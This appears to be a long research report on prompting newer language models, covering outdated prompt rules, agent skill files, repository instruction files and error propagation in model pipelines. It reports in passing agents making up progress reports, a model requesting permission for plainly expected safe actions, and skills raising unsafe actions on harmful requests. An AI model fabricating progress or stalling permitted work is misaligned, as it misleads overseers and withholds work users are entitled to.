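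These counts are tiny, and the explanation of GPT-5's loss rests on three of the 79 errors it made with the rules on the full set. At least one of the GPT-4o cases is also wrong. In the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, each term is supposed to be the previous term plus its own position. Khan gives 18 as the next term and counts GPT-4o's answer of 17 as an error that the rules prevented. But the differences between the terms are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the next term is 17. The stated pattern also gives 17 if the positions start from zero, as they must to produce the terms shown. Correcting Khan's answer reduces the rules' lead on GPT-4o from four problems to two.

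### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

Both companies have moved from detailed procedures toward shorter prompts, mainly for agents that write code. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had no built-in reasoning. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* recommended three reminders for agents: keep going until the problem is solved, use tools instead of guessing, and plan before every tool call. In OpenAI's internal testing, these reminders raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by close to 20%. In a test of explicit planning, planning raised the pass rate by 4%.

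The prompt OpenAI used for its best GPT-4.1 score on that test was much longer. It listed eight steps, from understanding the problem to a final reflection, and explained most of them in detail. It also repeated its main instructions, with some words in capitals, telling the model that it "MUST plan extensively" and should "NEVER" stop without a solution.

When GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* said that the model often needed less support and that shorter, clearer instructions sometimes worked better. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* warns developers not to carry over every instruction from an older prompt. It explains that old prompts often over-specify the process because earlier models needed more help to stay on track. With GPT-5.5, the extra detail can add noise, restrict the range of solutions the model considers, or make its answers mechanical.

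OpenAI's example of a prompt to avoid tells the model to inspect A, then B, compare every field, think through every exception, choose a tool, call it and explain the whole process. Its preferred example tells the model to resolve a customer's issue and lists what counts as success, such as deciding eligibility from the available policy and account data. OpenAI also advises using words such as "always" and "never" only for requirements without exceptions, such as safety rules.

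The GPT-5.5 advice comes without measurements, but OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* includes some. In a sample of OpenAI's own tests of coding agents, leaner system prompts raised evaluation scores by roughly 10% to 15%, while reducing tokens by 41% to 66% and cost by 33% to 67%. (A *system prompt* is the standing instructions that a developer's software sends to the model with each request.) The company describes these figures as "directional" and says results will vary.

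It is also unclear whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. From a score of 60%, a 10% relative gain would give 66%, and a 10-point gain would give 70%. OpenAI attributes the benefits of leaner prompts to removing repeated instructions and examples and simplifying tool descriptions, so the results are good evidence against padding but weaker evidence that rules about how to reason hurt performance.

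Anthropic made a larger cut to the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations.

Under one of the old rules, Claude was to write no code comments by default, and never more than one short line. Anthropic knew this was wrong when users wanted fuller documentation or complicated code needed a longer explanation, but it accepted the trade-off because older models often wrote incorrect comments. The new prompt tells Claude to write code that reads like the code around it and to match how heavily that code is commented. The two instructions lead to much the same result in a project with few comments, but in a heavily commented one the old rule would produce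 code that doesn't fit.

Anthropic also found conflicting instructions when it read transcripts of its own employees using Claude Code. A single request could include both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, the skill files and the user each contributed instructions. Claude could generally work out what the user wanted, but it had to think harder before acting.

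The 80% figure overstates how much guidance disappeared, because Anthropic moved some of it elsewhere. Instructions for reviewing and verifying code went into skill files that Claude opens when it needs them, and instructions for using tools went into the tools' descriptions. A model reviewing code may still read much of what the old system prompt contained.

### Whether old rules are useless or harmful

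Anthropic's cut supports the claim that most of the old rules had become useless, since removing them made no measurable difference on those tests. It doesn't show that old rules do harm, or that new models need no guidance.

Tests that show "no measurable loss" can miss a real one, as an earlier incident at the same company shows. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line that the company added to the system prompt on April 16, 2026, because the new Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write too much. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final responses, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss. After users complained about quality, the company ran broader tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic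 removed the line on April 20.

The company's usual tests had therefore missed a loss of about 3%. If that means 3 percentage points on a test where the model scores about 70%, detecting a loss that small would take around 1,800 separate tasks for each prompt. The incident also shows that a single plausible line can worsen a recent model's performance, although this line was new and written for that model.

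There is less evidence that *old* rules do harm. The clearest measurement is Khan's result on GPT-5, which is 2.4 points on one set of arithmetic problems. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that skill files written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and "can degrade output quality", but gives no figures.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* describes specific instructions that can cause problems in newer models. Developers used to write rules such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." because models used their tools too rarely. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt, so the same wording can make them use tools too often. Telling a model to check its work reliably catches errors on most Claude models, but Claude Opus 5 does this without being told, and the instruction may make it check too much, which wastes time and tokens. Claude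 Fable 5.1 already uses less formatting than earlier models, so a long instruction against bullet points and bold text can make it leave out structure that the content needs.

Each of these rules corrected a habit that has since changed. Suppose six requests out of ten need a web search. An older model searches for only four of them, and a forceful rule brings it up to six. If a newer model already searches for the right six, the same rule may push it to eight. The rule does harm because it encourages more searching regardless of how much the model needs that correction. An instruction that describes the right result, such as "use this tool when the answer depends on recent events", is less likely to overcorrect.

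OpenAI similarly reports that repeating "ask first" or "wait for approval" in a prompt can make GPT-5.6 request permission for safe actions that the user plainly expects. It also recommends checking whether "Be concise" is still useful, because GPT-5.6 already writes more briefly than GPT-5.5 and the instruction can make its answers too short.

Some old instructions now fail because they trigger a safeguard in a newer model. Claude Fable 5 has a safeguard meant to stop people from extracting its private reasoning. According to Anthropic, a prompt that tells the model to write out or explain that reasoning in its response can trigger the safeguard. The model then refuses, and software set up to handle refusals passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A developer who kept a "show your thinking" instruction from an earlier prompt could therefore end up using a weaker model on some requests.

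To show that a rule has become harmful with newer models, a tester needs four scores: the old model with and without the rule, and the new model with and without it. Khan's study has all four, though the older models were tested on few problems. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published such a set. Their tests are internal, mostly about coding, and often involve several changes at once, so outsiders can't tell which rules became harmful or whether the same would happen in law or medicine.

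### Guidance that newer models still get

OpenAI and Anthropic still advise giving new models some guidance. The recommended structure for a complex GPT-5.5 prompt has seven parts, including the goal, constraints and rules for when to stop. It opens by describing the model's role, a step some prompt writers had dismissed as unnecessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*.

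OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, from late 2026, offers long, specific instructions for particular behaviours. One set, on coding, tells the model to reuse existing code where it can, write new tests only in certain cases, and avoid dense one-line expressions and unnecessary layers of abstraction. Others cover writing for outside readers and finishing long tasks. OpenAI presents them as starting points for developers who notice a particular problem, and gives no figures for how well they work.

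Anthropic makes a stronger claim for an instruction telling Claude Fable 5 to check each statement in a progress report against its tool results and to say plainly when something is unverified. Anthropic reports that in its tests, this instruction nearly eliminated made-up reports of progress, even on tasks designed to provoke them. Evidently, a short rule can still correct a habit in a capable model.

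Too little guidance also causes problems. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* notes that Claude may follow instructions that are too specific even when it should change course. If instructions are too vague, Claude fills the gaps with common industry practice, which may not suit the task.

OpenAI has kept one rule in its prompts for coding agents almost unchanged and nearly reversed another. In 2025 it told GPT-4.1 to keep going until it had completely resolved the user's request, and the prompts for GPT-6.2, more than a year and several models later, say almost the same thing. The GPT-4.1 prompt also called too little testing the "NUMBER ONE failure mode" and told the model to test its code many times. For GPT-6 Astra, which tends to test small changes more than they need, OpenAI suggests telling the model not to write tests that would only mirror the code when a change is minor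 and reversible.

Both rules address the model's habits, so a developer has to test each new model to find out whether it still needs them. OpenAI recommends starting from a prompt that works, then removing one group of instructions at a time and rerunning the same tests each time. Facts about a particular project should stay useful for longer. Anthropic gives the example of a team that keeps all its type definitions (descriptions of the kinds of data a program uses) in one file. A better model may infer such a convention from the existing code more quickly, but if the convention isn't clear from the code, someone still has to write it down.

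## Expert-written skill files for AI agents

The best results for written guidance come from skill files, the stored procedures that agents consult. These files mostly contain the details of a particular kind of work, such as where to find a data source or which statistical method a profession uses, whereas most of the strategy prompts in earlier sections describe a way of thinking. In the main benchmark for skill files, they improved results for every combination of model and agent software tested. The benefit is much smaller when nobody has matched the files to the task beforehand.

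### What a skill file contains

A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a name and a one-line description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. At first the agent loads only the names and descriptions of the available skills. It opens the full instructions if a description seems to fit the task, so a developer can install many skills without filling the model's context.

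A skill for analyzing hedge funds, for example, explains how to look up a fund in the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) database, how the fund's quarterly filings are laid out, and how to compare one quarter with the next. Most skills are short. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million skills in public collections, and the median SKILL.md in the large sample they downloaded was about 1,200 tokens long.

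### Results when the skills match the task

SkillsBench consists of 87 tasks in eight domains, most of which would take a human specialist one to four hours. Each task comes with relevant skills, but the task instructions never mention them, so the agent has to notice them. A script tests the result, and the agent passes only if every check succeeds. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and agent software on every task, three times with skills and three times without.

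Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The table shows eight of them.

| Agent software and model | No skills | With skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 |
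| OpenHands, GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 |

The small MiniMax M2.7 scored slightly higher with skills than the much stronger GLM 5.1 did without them. But weak models did not always gain the most, and strong models also gained a lot. GPT-5.5, which had the highest score without skills, improved by 15.8 points.

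A model that starts higher has less room to improve, so Li and colleagues also calculated a normalized gain:

g = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Here p₀ is the pass rate without skills and p₁ is the pass rate with them. For GPT-5.5 in OpenHands, the formula gives (0.673 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515), or about 33%, so skills eliminated about a third of its failures. The average over all 18 combinations was 25.5%.

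On some tasks, skills raised the pass rate from near zero to over two thirds. No agent completed the hedge-fund task without skills, but 68.5% of attempts succeeded with them. On a flood-risk task, agents without skills tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and 1.9% of attempts succeeded. The skill named the method that US government hydrologists use, the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, and gave the function calls for it. With the skill, 68.5% of attempts succeeded.

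Gains also varied by domain.

| Domain | Gain in points | No skills | With skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
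| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that models gain least in software and mathematics because their training already covers these subjects well. But each domain has so few tasks that one or two can change how the domains rank. The ten tasks that gained most account for almost half of the total improvement, and the other 77 gained about 10 points on average.

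### Where skills did little or did harm

The pass rate fell with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues compared attempts at these tasks with and without skills. Some skills prescribed a complicated procedure where a simple one would do, as in a task about adaptive cruise control. Some replaced a better approach that the agent would have used by itself, and others directed the agent to a tool that it couldn't debug.

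These explanations are plausible, but the drops are tiny. Each task had 54 attempts with skills and 54 without, so the largest drop, 7.4 points, is only four fewer successes and could easily be chance. The largest gain, 92.6 points on a task about simulating a language model's memory cache, is 50 more successes.

*The Regression Tax* (2026), which covers nearly 6,000 runs on office tasks, gives better evidence of harm. It counts regressions, which are tasks an agent completes without skills but fails with them. The best skills stood out mainly because they caused fewer regressions, and less because they helped agents solve more new tasks. Some skills changed an agent's behavior even though the agent never opened them. Others led agents to misread their input or skip checks they would otherwise have made. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), expert-curated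 skills raised accuracy on harmless tasks by 8.7 points, but they also raised the rate of unsafe actions on harmful requests by 12.7 points.

In SkillsBench, tasks with short, focused guidance tended to gain more. Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points, tasks with two or three gained 19.0, and tasks with four or more gained 10.1. The half of the tasks with the shortest total instructions gained about 20 points, while the five tasks with the longest gained 0.7. This agrees with Anthropic's advice to make skills for newer models less prescriptive. But SkillsBench compared different tasks and did not retest the same task with shorter skills, so the tasks with long skills may have been harder to help with.

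### How closely the skills fit the tests

Li and colleagues measured the 16.6-point gain on tasks they chose because skills should matter for them, so it doesn't estimate the gain on an ordinary task. Reviewers tried each candidate task with and without skills, and rejected it if there was no measurable difference or if agents could solve it without guidance. The skills were also unusually good, averaging 10.1 out of 12 on the team's quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. The team checked that people had written the task instructions, but its published rules for skills concern accuracy and generality and don't forbid using a model to help write them.

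Li and colleagues prohibited skills that contained answers or details specific to one task, but Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, argue that many skills came close to including them. In their example, the task is to find the days on which rivers flooded, and the skills together amount to a step-by-step solution. One explains how to download the water levels, another gives the exact web address of the flood thresholds, and a third contains code for counting the days.

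A task about a 3D scan supports this criticism. The curated skill included a warning not to convert the units. In a separate test, an agent that wrote its own skill assumed the measurements were in millimetres and got an answer off by a factor of a thousand. Li and colleagues later changed the scoring script to also accept the millimetre reading. The curated skill had therefore helped partly by indicating which of two defensible readings the script originally accepted.

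That separate test covered three combinations of model and software. One session wrote the skills, and a fresh session had access to them. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, so having more instructions available does not explain the gain from curated ones. Bad content may not have caused the drop, because the agent never looked at the skills in 10 of the 12 attempts that the team read, and an unread file should have little effect.

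### When the agent has to find the skill

Outside a benchmark, nobody gives an agent the right three files for each task. Liu and colleagues removed this advantage in stages, using 84 of the SkillsBench tasks and a collection of 34,198 public skills. First they told the agent to load all the curated skills. Then they let it choose, added irrelevant skills, and made it search the whole collection. Finally they took the curated skills out of the collection, so the agent could find only general ones.

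| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated, agent told to load them | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Curated, agent chooses | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Curated plus distractors | 43.5% | – | 33.7% |
| Found by search, curated included | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Found by search, curated removed | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| None | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

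Skills raised Claude's score by 15.8 points when it was given curated ones, 4.7 when it had to search for them, and 3.0 when it could find only general ones. This was partly because Claude often didn't load the skills it needed. It loaded all the curated skills in only 49% of attempts when no others were available, and in 31% when there were distractors. Searching also missed some of the right skills, since the best method put about two thirds of them in its top five results.

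Kimi and Qwen finished 2.0 and 0.8 points below their scores without skills, and Liu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills can mislead weaker models. But each score comes from 252 attempts, so chance could explain both drops, as well as Claude's remaining gain of 3.0 points. The safer conclusion is that general skills had little effect in either direction.

Having the agent rewrite the skills for the task recovered some of the loss. The agent reads the task and the skills it has found, attempts a solution, judges which advice was useful, and writes a new set of skills before starting again. When the curated skills were in the collection, rewriting raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2% and Qwen's from 26.7% to 30.8%, but lowered Kimi's from 33.5% to 26.7%. Without the curated skills, Claude's score barely changed, and Qwen and Kimi gained at most 3.3 points. Liu and colleagues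 conclude that refinement can only bring out useful content that the skills already contain.

The method also worked on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks not designed around skills. Claude passed 57.7% with no skills, 61.4% with the skills it found and 65.5% after rewriting them. Rewriting includes a practice attempt at the task, so some of this gain may come from the practice. When a model improved each skill without seeing the task, and the curated skills or a good substitute were available, Claude gained only about 2 points on either benchmark.

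### Handcrafted and generated skills

Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, compared human-written skills with model-written ones. They assembled 382 workplace tasks for six job roles and assigned each task one or more of 22 skills, such as working with PDFs or writing database queries. Each skill had a handcrafted version, which people had adapted from public sources, and a generated version, which a leading model had written as a broad reference. Thirteen models attempted each task with no skill, the handcrafted version or the generated one. The prompt included the skill, so the model did not have to find it, and the model had no tools.

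According to the paper's summary, weaker models benefit more consistently from skills. On tasks for engineers who build AI applications, skills raised the small Gemma 4 E4B's score by 14.2 points and GPT 5.4's by 3.1, but these gains come from different versions of the skills. Gemma rose from 15.3% to 29.5% with the generated skills, but only to 23.7% with the handcrafted ones. GPT 5.4 rose from 40.0% to 43.1% with the handcrafted skills and gained nothing from the generated ones.

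The reported average gain of 2.8 points has the same problem, because it uses whichever version did better for each model. Averaging the published scores separately shows that the 13 models completed 34.1% of the tasks with no skill, 34.1% with handcrafted skills and 36.8% with generated ones. The next table breaks these averages down by role.

| Role | No skill | Handcrafted | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
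| Data engineer | 49.4% | 49.4% | 51.6% |
| Data scientist | 32.9% | 33.2% | 38.0% |
| AI application engineer | 32.3% | 33.3% | 35.7% |
| Infrastructure engineer | 39.0% | 35.7% | 40.4% |
| Project manager | 16.9% | 20.6% | 21.6% |
| Software engineer | 26.9% | 25.5% | 26.0% |

Handcrafted skills helped with project managers' tasks but seem to have hurt performance on infrastructure engineers' tasks, where GPT 5.4 Mini's score fell from 60.0% to 43.7%. Generated skills averaged higher scores than handcrafted ones for every role and for 12 of the 13 models.

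This result does not show that models understand the work better than people do. The human-written database skill covers a single job, turning an unfamiliar database of one type into structured text. The model-generated one covers the main kinds of query, ways to speed them up, and several software libraries. Both are used for every task with the same label, so the broader one has an obvious advantage. A model also drafted 288 of the 382 tasks, which may have favored guidance written by a model.

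The result also makes the better results for short skills in SkillsBench easier to interpret. A short procedure works well when someone has matched it to the task, but a narrow skill may not cover what the task requires if the two share only a label such as "database".

A skill with the right label can still suit one role and not another. Belikova and colleagues had software revise the PDF skill after attempts at one role's tasks. Revising it on project managers' tasks raised scores on other tasks for that role by 11.7 points, and doing the same for data scientists raised theirs by 6.2 points. Swapping the two versions lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers use PDFs to write summaries for executives, while data scientists extract data from them, so a procedure for one job can omit steps the other needs. The experiment covers only one skill and two roles, so the size of the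 loss for other skills and roles is unknown.

### Instructions for a whole code repository

Many programmers keep a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md with their code. It typically describes how the project is organized, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow. An agent gets this file at the start of every task, even when the file isn't relevant to that task.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested such files on 138 real programming tasks from 12 projects whose developers had already added one. Four agents attempted each task with no file, with the developers' file, and with a file the agent had generated.

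| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

Developers' files raised the average success rate by 2.4 points, and generated files lowered it by about 2. Either change could be due to chance, but the 4-point difference between the two kinds of file is less likely to be. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from well-known projects, generated files lowered the average by 0.5 points. Generated files also raised costs by 20% to 23%, and developers' files raised them by up to 19%.

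The agents followed the instructions. They used one installation tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the cost. Project overviews did not help them find the relevant code sooner.

Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that generated files mostly repeated the project's documentation. When they deleted that documentation, the generated files raised success by 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' files. The usefulness of the generated files therefore depended on what else the agent could read.

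*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found that context files had no measurable effect on success for Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, although 17 tasks were too few to detect a moderate one. In the near misses, the agents usually had the relevant facts but made a poor design choice or a coding error, which a description of the project could not have prevented.

One project's file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, and this fact did change how an agent worked. With the warning, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and attempts took about a quarter less time. The comparison covered five tasks and was not planned. Success rates don't measure this benefit, and they also wouldn't measure whether code follows a team's conventions more closely.

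### Supplying knowledge and prescribing reasoning

Skills seem to help where general reasoning advice does not because they contain information the model lacks. For example, a model can't work out the web address of a table of flood thresholds by thinking step by step. Advice to think in steps adds little because a reasoning model already does so without being told. This explains why GPT-5.5 could gain so much from skills and so little from short strategy cards for mathematics. It also fits the AGENTS.md results, where generated files helped only after the researchers removed other sources of the same information.

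"Lacks" may be too strong, though, because the Log-Pearson distribution is standard in hydrology and a large model has almost certainly encountered it in training. Without the skill, the agents didn't use it. The skill specified one suitable method among the many that a model could have tried.

In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that selecting and ordering known steps matters more than supplying new facts. They compared 528 matched sets of attempts and had a model classify how each skill had affected the agent. The skill provided a usable procedure, such as a sequence of commands or a list of checks, in 65.7% of cases. It supplied knowledge that the agent otherwise lacked in only 4.5%. However, a model had written these skills from records of agents' earlier attempts, so they were unlikely to contain anything new to a model. Expert-written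 skills could supply missing facts more often.

A procedure in this sense is still very different from general advice. Jiang and colleagues also tried two simpler kinds of guidance on 26 command-line tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 50.0% of attempts with no guidance, 47.7% with a short plan based on the task's instructions, 59.2% with a template for writing tests first, and 79.2% with a skill. The skills apparently came from successful attempts at the same tasks, so the last figure shows how much a skill can help when it matches the task very closely.

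Skills can also contain advice on how to reason, and this advice can fail like any other strategy prompt. Jiang and colleagues found that agents misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10.0% of attempts with skills, often by following a procedure whose assumptions no longer held. OpenAI warns that unclear skill files can make GPT-6 Astra stop early, which is an example of the same weakness.

A procedure may also omit steps that its author takes for granted. *Skill Transfer* (2026) gave weaker models skills built around a stronger one, and in six of eight cases the models did worse than with no skill. On a set of spreadsheet tasks, the original skill raised GPT-5.4's pass rate from 59.0% to 67.5% but lowered GPT-5.4 mini's from 48.0% to 39.5%. Adapting the skills to the weaker models reversed the losses. The version adapted for GPT-5.4 mini also raised GPT-5.4's pass rate further, to 81.3%.

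## How a faulty prompt spreads through a multi-step pipeline

A skill file or a list of rules usually guides one model through a whole task. Many systems instead use a *pipeline*, a fixed sequence of model calls, each with its own prompt. One call might plan a solution, the next carry out the plan, a third check the result, and a fourth combine the results of several attempts. Later steps can catch earlier mistakes, but a faulty instruction in one prompt can also spoil the work of steps whose prompts are sound.

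### One bad rule and four steps

The $40 shirt from Khan's tests should cost $27 after 25% off and then a further 10% off the sale price. Suppose the planning prompt contains the rule "Add all discounts together before applying them." The rule works when there is only one discount, so its author could easily miss the fault in testing.

The planning step follows the rule and writes "Take 35% off $40." The solving step carries out this instruction correctly and gets $26. It could correct the plan only if it also received the original problem and were allowed to depart from its instructions.

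If the checking step gets only the plan and the calculation, it will confirm that 35% off $40 is $26. If it gets the original problem and works out the price itself, it can find the error. But if the developer has also put the discount rule in the checking prompt, it will approve $26 and would reject the correct answer, $27.

The combining step takes the most common answer from, say, five attempts. If one attempt gives $28 because of an arithmetic slip, or $27 because it doesn't follow the rule, the step still returns the answer the other four share.

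Nothing in this run looks like a failure, since every step finishes normally. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for systems that combine several models, found that faulty runs often end without any error signal. An instruction that the model can't follow is easier to notice. For example, an early step in a system called AgentVerse has to list a set number of agents in a strict format. When *MASLab* (2025) ran AgentVerse with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, formatting errors caused 57% of the failures on MATH and 53% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. AgentVerse was an outlier among the systems tested, but the developer could see that these runs had produced no answer.

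### How errors add up along the chain

Suppose that each of the four steps succeeds 95% of the time, that they fail independently, and that no step repairs another's mistakes. The final answer is right only if all four succeed, which has a probability of

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

Almost one answer in five is wrong, although no step fails more than one time in twenty.

The result doesn't depend much on the assumption that the steps fail independently. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a mathematical study of how to combine unreliable problem-solvers, gives the limits without that assumption. If the steps always fail on different questions, the failures add up to 20% and the pipeline gets 80% right. If they all fail on the same questions, it gets 95% right.

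If later steps don't repair errors, a pipeline can't succeed more often than its worst step. Suppose a bad rule in a four-step pipeline lowers the planning step's success rate to 60% while the other three steps stay at 95%. The pipeline then succeeds about 51% of the time (0.60 × 0.95³). Making the other three steps perfect would raise this only to 60%.

### What a check can recover

Aksu also derives how much a checking step improves the answers it accepts:

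odds after the check = odds before the check × β/α

The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. The checker accepts a share β of right answers and a share α of wrong ones, which multiplies the odds by β/α. If 60% of answers are right, the odds are 60/40, or 1.5. If β is 90% and α is 30%, the odds triple to 4.5, so about 82% of the accepted answers are right. The pipeline has to retry or discard the rejected answers.

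The calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent of the solver's, which is false if both follow the same faulty rule. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 60 are right, 20 contain random errors and 20 are wrong because of the rule. A checker with the same rule might accept 90% of the last group, the same rate as for right answers. It would accept 54 right answers, 6 with random errors and 18 that are wrong because of the rule, so only 69% of the accepted answers would be right.

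### What voting can remove

Majority voting has a similar weakness, as a comparison of two pipelines shows. In the first, every question has a 60% chance of success on each attempt. In the second, a bad strategy makes 20% of questions fail every time, while the rest succeed 75% of the time. A single run of the second pipeline also scores 60% (0.80 × 0.75). The table shows the results of majority voting when each pipeline answers every question several times, assuming the attempts are independent and all wrong votes on a question agree.

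| Votes per question | Every question succeeds 60% of the time | 20% always fail, the rest succeed 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 71.7% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.6% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 79.7% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 80.0% |

With enough votes, the first pipeline approaches 100% accuracy, because the right answer is the more likely one on every question. The second, which has the bad strategy, can never pass 80%. A developer who tested single runs could not tell them apart, and one who tried five votes would prefer the second. The first does better only after about 15 votes.

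Repetition therefore removes random errors but not the errors that a shared prompt causes. Random errors are even easier to remove than the table suggests, because they tend to differ. If one wrong attempt gives $28 and another gives $23, the right answer can win with less than half the votes. Attempts that follow the discount rule all give $26, so their votes go to the same wrong answer.

### Shared errors in practice

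Voting helps much more on some tasks than on others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K from self-consistency voting, so many of the errors there must have differed between attempts. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports that when models approved or rejected items, for instance by deciding whether evidence supported a claim, a majority of three attempts was hardly better than a single attempt. Repeated attempts by one model had a median estimated error correlation of 1.00, where 1 means that they share all their errors.

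Using several models doesn't guarantee independent votes either. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek each made trading calls on the same stocks. The number of independent votes that three voters are worth is

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It was 0.96, so the three models were worth 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% if their errors had been independent.

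In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Shared errors explain only part of the vote's lower score, since weaker models also voted. Neither of these studies identified a faulty prompt, so similar training or a misleading question can apparently have the same effect as a bad rule.

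If a shared prompt causes shared errors, varying the strategy across attempts might help. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested this with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, which attempted each of 50 olympiad-level problems eight times. With one prompt for all eight attempts, the model solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. With three mixtures of four strategies, including "small cases first" and "work backwards", it solved 38, 40 and 40.

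Nitarach's results show no clear effect of diversity on performance, although Nitarach concludes that more diversity makes it worse. The runs with the ordinary prompt ranged from 34 to 42, and each mixture had only one run. The proposed explanation, that the attempts' errors were already uncorrelated, doesn't follow from the data, because the formula used to estimate the correlation gives −1/(N − 1) for N attempts regardless of how many were right. The ordinary prompt also had no known fault, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture would help when one strategy is bad.

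Some right answers lost the vote. In a separate analysis that Nitarach cites, the same model produced the right answer at least once in 20 attempts on about 45 of the 50 problems. A good checker could have picked some of the right answers that the vote rejected.

### The wording of the checking prompt

A judge model can do the checking, but its verdict can depend on the wording of its prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* combined 12 datasets with several kinds of grading to make 33 tasks. It ran each task with five models and five wordings, for 825 conditions in total. One wording asked whether a reply was "understandable", and another whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". Claude 3 Opus wrote the new wordings. Human annotators rated how well pairs of wordings matched in the task they asked for, and the average was 76 out of 100, so some wordings may differ in meaning.

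The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. When a judge answered the same prompt five times, kappa was 0.89. It averaged 0.40 across the five wordings in the main results table, though the text gives 0.24. People given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. The judges were most consistent on whether an answer followed from the evidence (0.69) and least consistent on the general quality of a dialogue (0.26).

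Rewording could also change which model seemed best. When a judge graded four models' answers to reading questions, a model's rank differed in 43.3% of the comparisons between wordings. On one set of dialogues, the ranking never changed.

Kappa often overstates the instability. On a ten-point scale, it counts a 7 and an 8 as a complete disagreement, the same as a 1 and a 10. On yes-or-no questions, it can be low just because nearly all the verdicts are the same. The original prompt gave the same verdict as most of the wordings in 94.7% of yes-or-no cases and 44.0% of rating-scale cases.

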